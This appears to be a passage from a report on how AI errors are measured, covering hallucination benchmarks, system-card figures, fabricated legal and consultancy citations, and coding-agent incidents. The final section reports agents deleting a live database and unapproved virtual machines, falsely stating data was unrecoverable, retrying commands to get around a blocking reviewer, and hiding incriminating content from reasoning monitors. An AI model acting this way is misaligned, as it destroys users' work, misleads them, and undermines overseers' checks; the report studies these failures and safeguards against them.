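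To test the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge the claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75%. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agreement rate doesn't separate the grader's false alarms from its misses. If the grader catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 2% of true ones, a measured error rate of 4.5% would mean a true rate of 3.2% by Rogan and Gladen's correction. If it instead catches 60% and never rejects a true claim, the true rate would be 7.5%. The people also judged only claims that the grader had extracted, so this test can't reveal errors in claims it overlooked.

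### Low error rates and harder prompts

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) applied the same method to GPT-5.2 Thinking. With browsing, the model had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five domains, including legal questions and current events. In *HalluHard*, 35.6% of the model's claims about law failed even with web search. *HalluHard* asks harder questions and also rejects true claims that the cited source doesn't support.

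A law firm can't tell from either number how often the model will fail on the firm's questions. It would have to check a sample of the model's answers to them.

OpenAI's later cards use harder prompts. *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update to ChatGPT, reports results on three prompt sets: fact-heavy conversations, conversations where users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% fewer on the other two sets. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates on these sets don't reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use.

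OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses only conversations that users flagged. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. The second is easy to grade because a user has already located the mistake, but users flag only the mistakes they notice. A council member who believed the 23% figure would not report it. The set also favours new models, because it includes prompts that earlier models got wrong but leaves out prompts that only the new model gets wrong.

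OpenAI can also check its models' written reasoning, which users can't see. Before releasing GPT-5.2 Thinking, it ran monitors over this reasoning in a large sample of real traffic. The monitors looked for deception, which OpenAI defines broadly enough to include invented facts and citations, false reports of what a tool returned, and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. They found deception 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Such monitors might catch a confident answer that followed reasoning full of doubt, but not a mistake the model made without any sign of doubt.

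### When a format leaves no room for "I don't know"

In one of OpenAI's tests, the model receives questions about charts without the images and should point out that they are missing. Some prompts also include a strict formatting instruction, such as "Only output an integer".

| Model | Answered anyway, strict format | Answered anyway, lenient format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
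| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over abstaining. The strict format made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, so following the format instruction more closely seems to have made GPT-5.2 hallucinate more. However, GPT-5.2 also answered more often than GPT-5.1 under the lenient format, so the strict format explains only part of the increase.

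A program that checked for an integer would accept all of these invented answers. A program could easily prevent them by confirming that an image is attached before sending the question. The developer could also specify a code for "no image", just as a schema can allow an empty value for missing data.

### Labelling real conversations by hand

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, used people instead of a model to grade the answers. Their test set, AuthenHallu, comes from a million conversations that users had with 25 models between April and August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, removed unsafe ones, and grouped the rest by topic. They then excluded stories and code, which are hard to judge objectively, and selected 400 typical conversations, drawing from each topic in proportion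 to its size.

Three annotators labelled the first 200 conversations, and one of them labelled the other 200. On the first 200, the three agreed only moderately on whether an answer contained a hallucination (multi-rater kappa of 0.59), even though all of them had training for the task.

Hallucinations appeared in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%. The rate was 60% for mathematics and for questions about dates. But 85 of the 251 were answers that didn't fit the question, which would often count as broken instructions in this report. In one example, a user asks how to make amphetamines and the model describes what they are. Counting only answers that conflict with known facts gives 157 of 800, or about 20%. The models are from 2023, so neither figure describes current chatbots.

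The set is more useful for testing detectors. Ren and colleagues gave each question and answer to six open models, without any evidence, and asked them whether the answer contained a hallucination.

| Detector | Precision | Hallucinations caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 63% | 65% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 72% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 50% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 49% | 52% |
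| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 46% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 28% | 38% |
| Flagging every answer | 31% | 100% | 48% |

The last row follows from the base rate. By F1, Mistral did worse than flagging everything, and three other models did only slightly better. Majority votes among three or five models didn't beat Qwen3 32B, probably because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Showing the models the earlier part of the conversation lowered F1 for five of the six.

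Qwen3 also wrongly flagged about 17% of the sound answers, so if 5% of answers were faulty, only about one in six of its flags would be correct. The human annotators' labels matched one another with an average F1 of only 74%, though, so a perfect score isn't realistic. Stronger models with web search would presumably do better, but the experiment is good evidence against asking a mid-sized model to judge answers from memory.

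### Journalists scoring news answers

For some subjects, an organisation can ask people who already know the material to check the answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries ask ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. The journalists scored about 3,000 answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

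At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing.

An answer can be true and still credit the wrong outlet, so the 45% is not a hallucination rate. The accuracy figure is close to OpenAI's measurement for GPT-4o, which made a major error in 20.6% of responses. This may be a coincidence, because the questions and standards differed. The journalists scored the assistants in mid-2025, and companies have since replaced the models behind them.

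A reader could catch many of the sourcing faults by opening the linked article and looking for the claim. That takes a few minutes per claim, and few people would probably do it for a news summary they requested to save time. The assistant's publisher can more easily run this check automatically, because it already has the retrieved pages.

### Drafts that hospital staff didn't use

Logs of what people do with outputs are easier to collect than labels. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every patient message, and staff could use the draft or ignore it.

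Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. Changes to the prompt raised the rate of use from 12% to 20%, with the clearest gains among physicians, who preferred shorter drafts. Support staff preferred more empathetic ones. A clinician may ignore a sound draft because it is too long or because no reply is needed, so the other 80% were not necessarily faulty.

The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that received no reply. If the 19.4% usage rate covers only messages that got a reply, staff used about 39 of every 1,000 drafts, and someone might have had to read the others too. Staff answered messages 6.76% faster with the drafts but needed slightly more steps.

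This matters for safety as well as efficiency, since physicians in the simulated-inbox experiment missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. A program that predicted which messages needed a reply could reduce the number of drafts to review before anyone tried to make reviewers more careful. The logs can't show whether staff caught the errors in the drafts they used, so someone would have to reread a random sample of the sent replies to find out.

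### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers for a plaintiff suing an airline filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the lawyers responsible $5,000.

One of them had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were. ChatGPT was acting as a judge model working from memory, and it had invented the cases itself. Searching a legal database for the six names would have exposed the problem. The search would have taken half an hour at five minutes per citation, which is roughly how long the students in *HalluHard* needed for each claim.

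The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of similar court cases, which already listed hundreds in 2025. This count is a minimum, because the database includes a case only after someone has noticed the fabrication and a court has addressed it. It also can't be converted into a rate, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with a model and checked properly.

### Consultancy reports

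In 2025, Deloitte had to correct an A$440,000 report on welfare compliance that it had written for the Australian government. After publication, an academic who knew the field spotted references to works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid part of its fee and disclosed that it had used GPT-4o.

The quotation would have been the easiest error to catch. Once someone has found the judgment, a program can search it for the quoted words with almost no effort. Checking the references would have required a search of library catalogues and journal sites. Neither check requires an expert, although an expert found the errors.

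Two more firms, KPMG and EY, reportedly withdrew reports in 2026. *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* ("Has the AI hallucination problem really been solved?") (張, 2026), an opinion column on a Taiwanese news site, states that GPTZero examined 45 citations in KPMG's report on AI agents and found that only five pointed correctly to their sources. The others were misleading, partly invented or too vague to verify. EY's report contained false footnotes. These details may be unreliable, because the column also wrongly states that Deloitte repaid its whole fee. GPTZero benefits from such findings because it sells tools for detecting AI-written text.

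If the description of the KPMG report is accurate, a check that only confirmed that each source exists would have missed some of the faults. To find those, someone had to compare the sources with the text. At five minutes each, checking 45 citations would take a little under four hours. An automatic judge with web search could do a first pass for a few dollars at most and leave the doubtful citations to a person.

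張 also cites ChatSee.ai's analysis of more than 10,000 failures of business AI systems, in which hallucinations accounted for less than 10% and problems with carrying out tasks and handing them over to people accounted for 31.1%. Even if the count is sound, it covers only failures that companies noticed. Hallucinations are probably undercounted, because a false figure in a report is easier to overlook than a crash and can go unnoticed for years.

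### Agents that ignored an instruction

An agent that can run commands can break an instruction and destroy data before anyone reads its output. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no further changes without permission. It then wrote that he couldn't restore the data, which turned out to be false.

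Lemkin could test the second statement by attempting the restoration. A check of the finished output would have come too late to prevent the deletion. The agent shouldn't have had permission to delete live data during a freeze, and Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. This separation takes some engineering work, but it doesn't depend on a detector or on the model following instructions.

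OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their active processes and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost.

The instruction "Delete only these three machines" is a verifiable constraint. A few lines of code could compare each name in a deletion command with the approved list and block the deletion of any other machine. A judge model would be slower and less reliable for this check, but it can cover commands that nobody has written a rule for.

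Some products already include such a judge. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a second model reviews certain risky commands and can block them before they run. When OpenAI tested what agents do after a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting tried to get around the refusal in 5% of trials, usually by submitting a similar command again, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A block therefore has to apply to repeated attempts as well.

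Requiring approval before risky actions also helps. In deliberately tricky workplace simulations, OpenAI compared agents with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and its rate of destructive actions from 2.9% to zero. It leads to some interruptions for the user, and it works only if the model follows it, so it is a weaker safeguard than removing a permission.

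These cases don't show how often agents ignore instructions. OpenAI has tried to estimate this by replaying 50,319 internal coding tasks with different models and having a judge look for misbehaviour in their reasoning. The judge raised at least a minor flag on 14.80% of tasks for GPT-6 Sol and 19.67% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and flags for ignored instructions were among those that fell most. Serious flags were rare, with 42 for the newer model and 66 for the older one.

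The minor flags cover several kinds of misbehaviour, so 14.80% is not the rate of ignored instructions. OpenAI staff may also give their agents different work than customers do. The judge depends on what the models write in their reasoning, which is a further problem. GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar simulation, but OpenAI also found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the drop could reflect misbehaviour that the judge did not detect. Comparing the commands an agent ran with its instructions would avoid this weakness, at least for instructions as definite as a list of machines.
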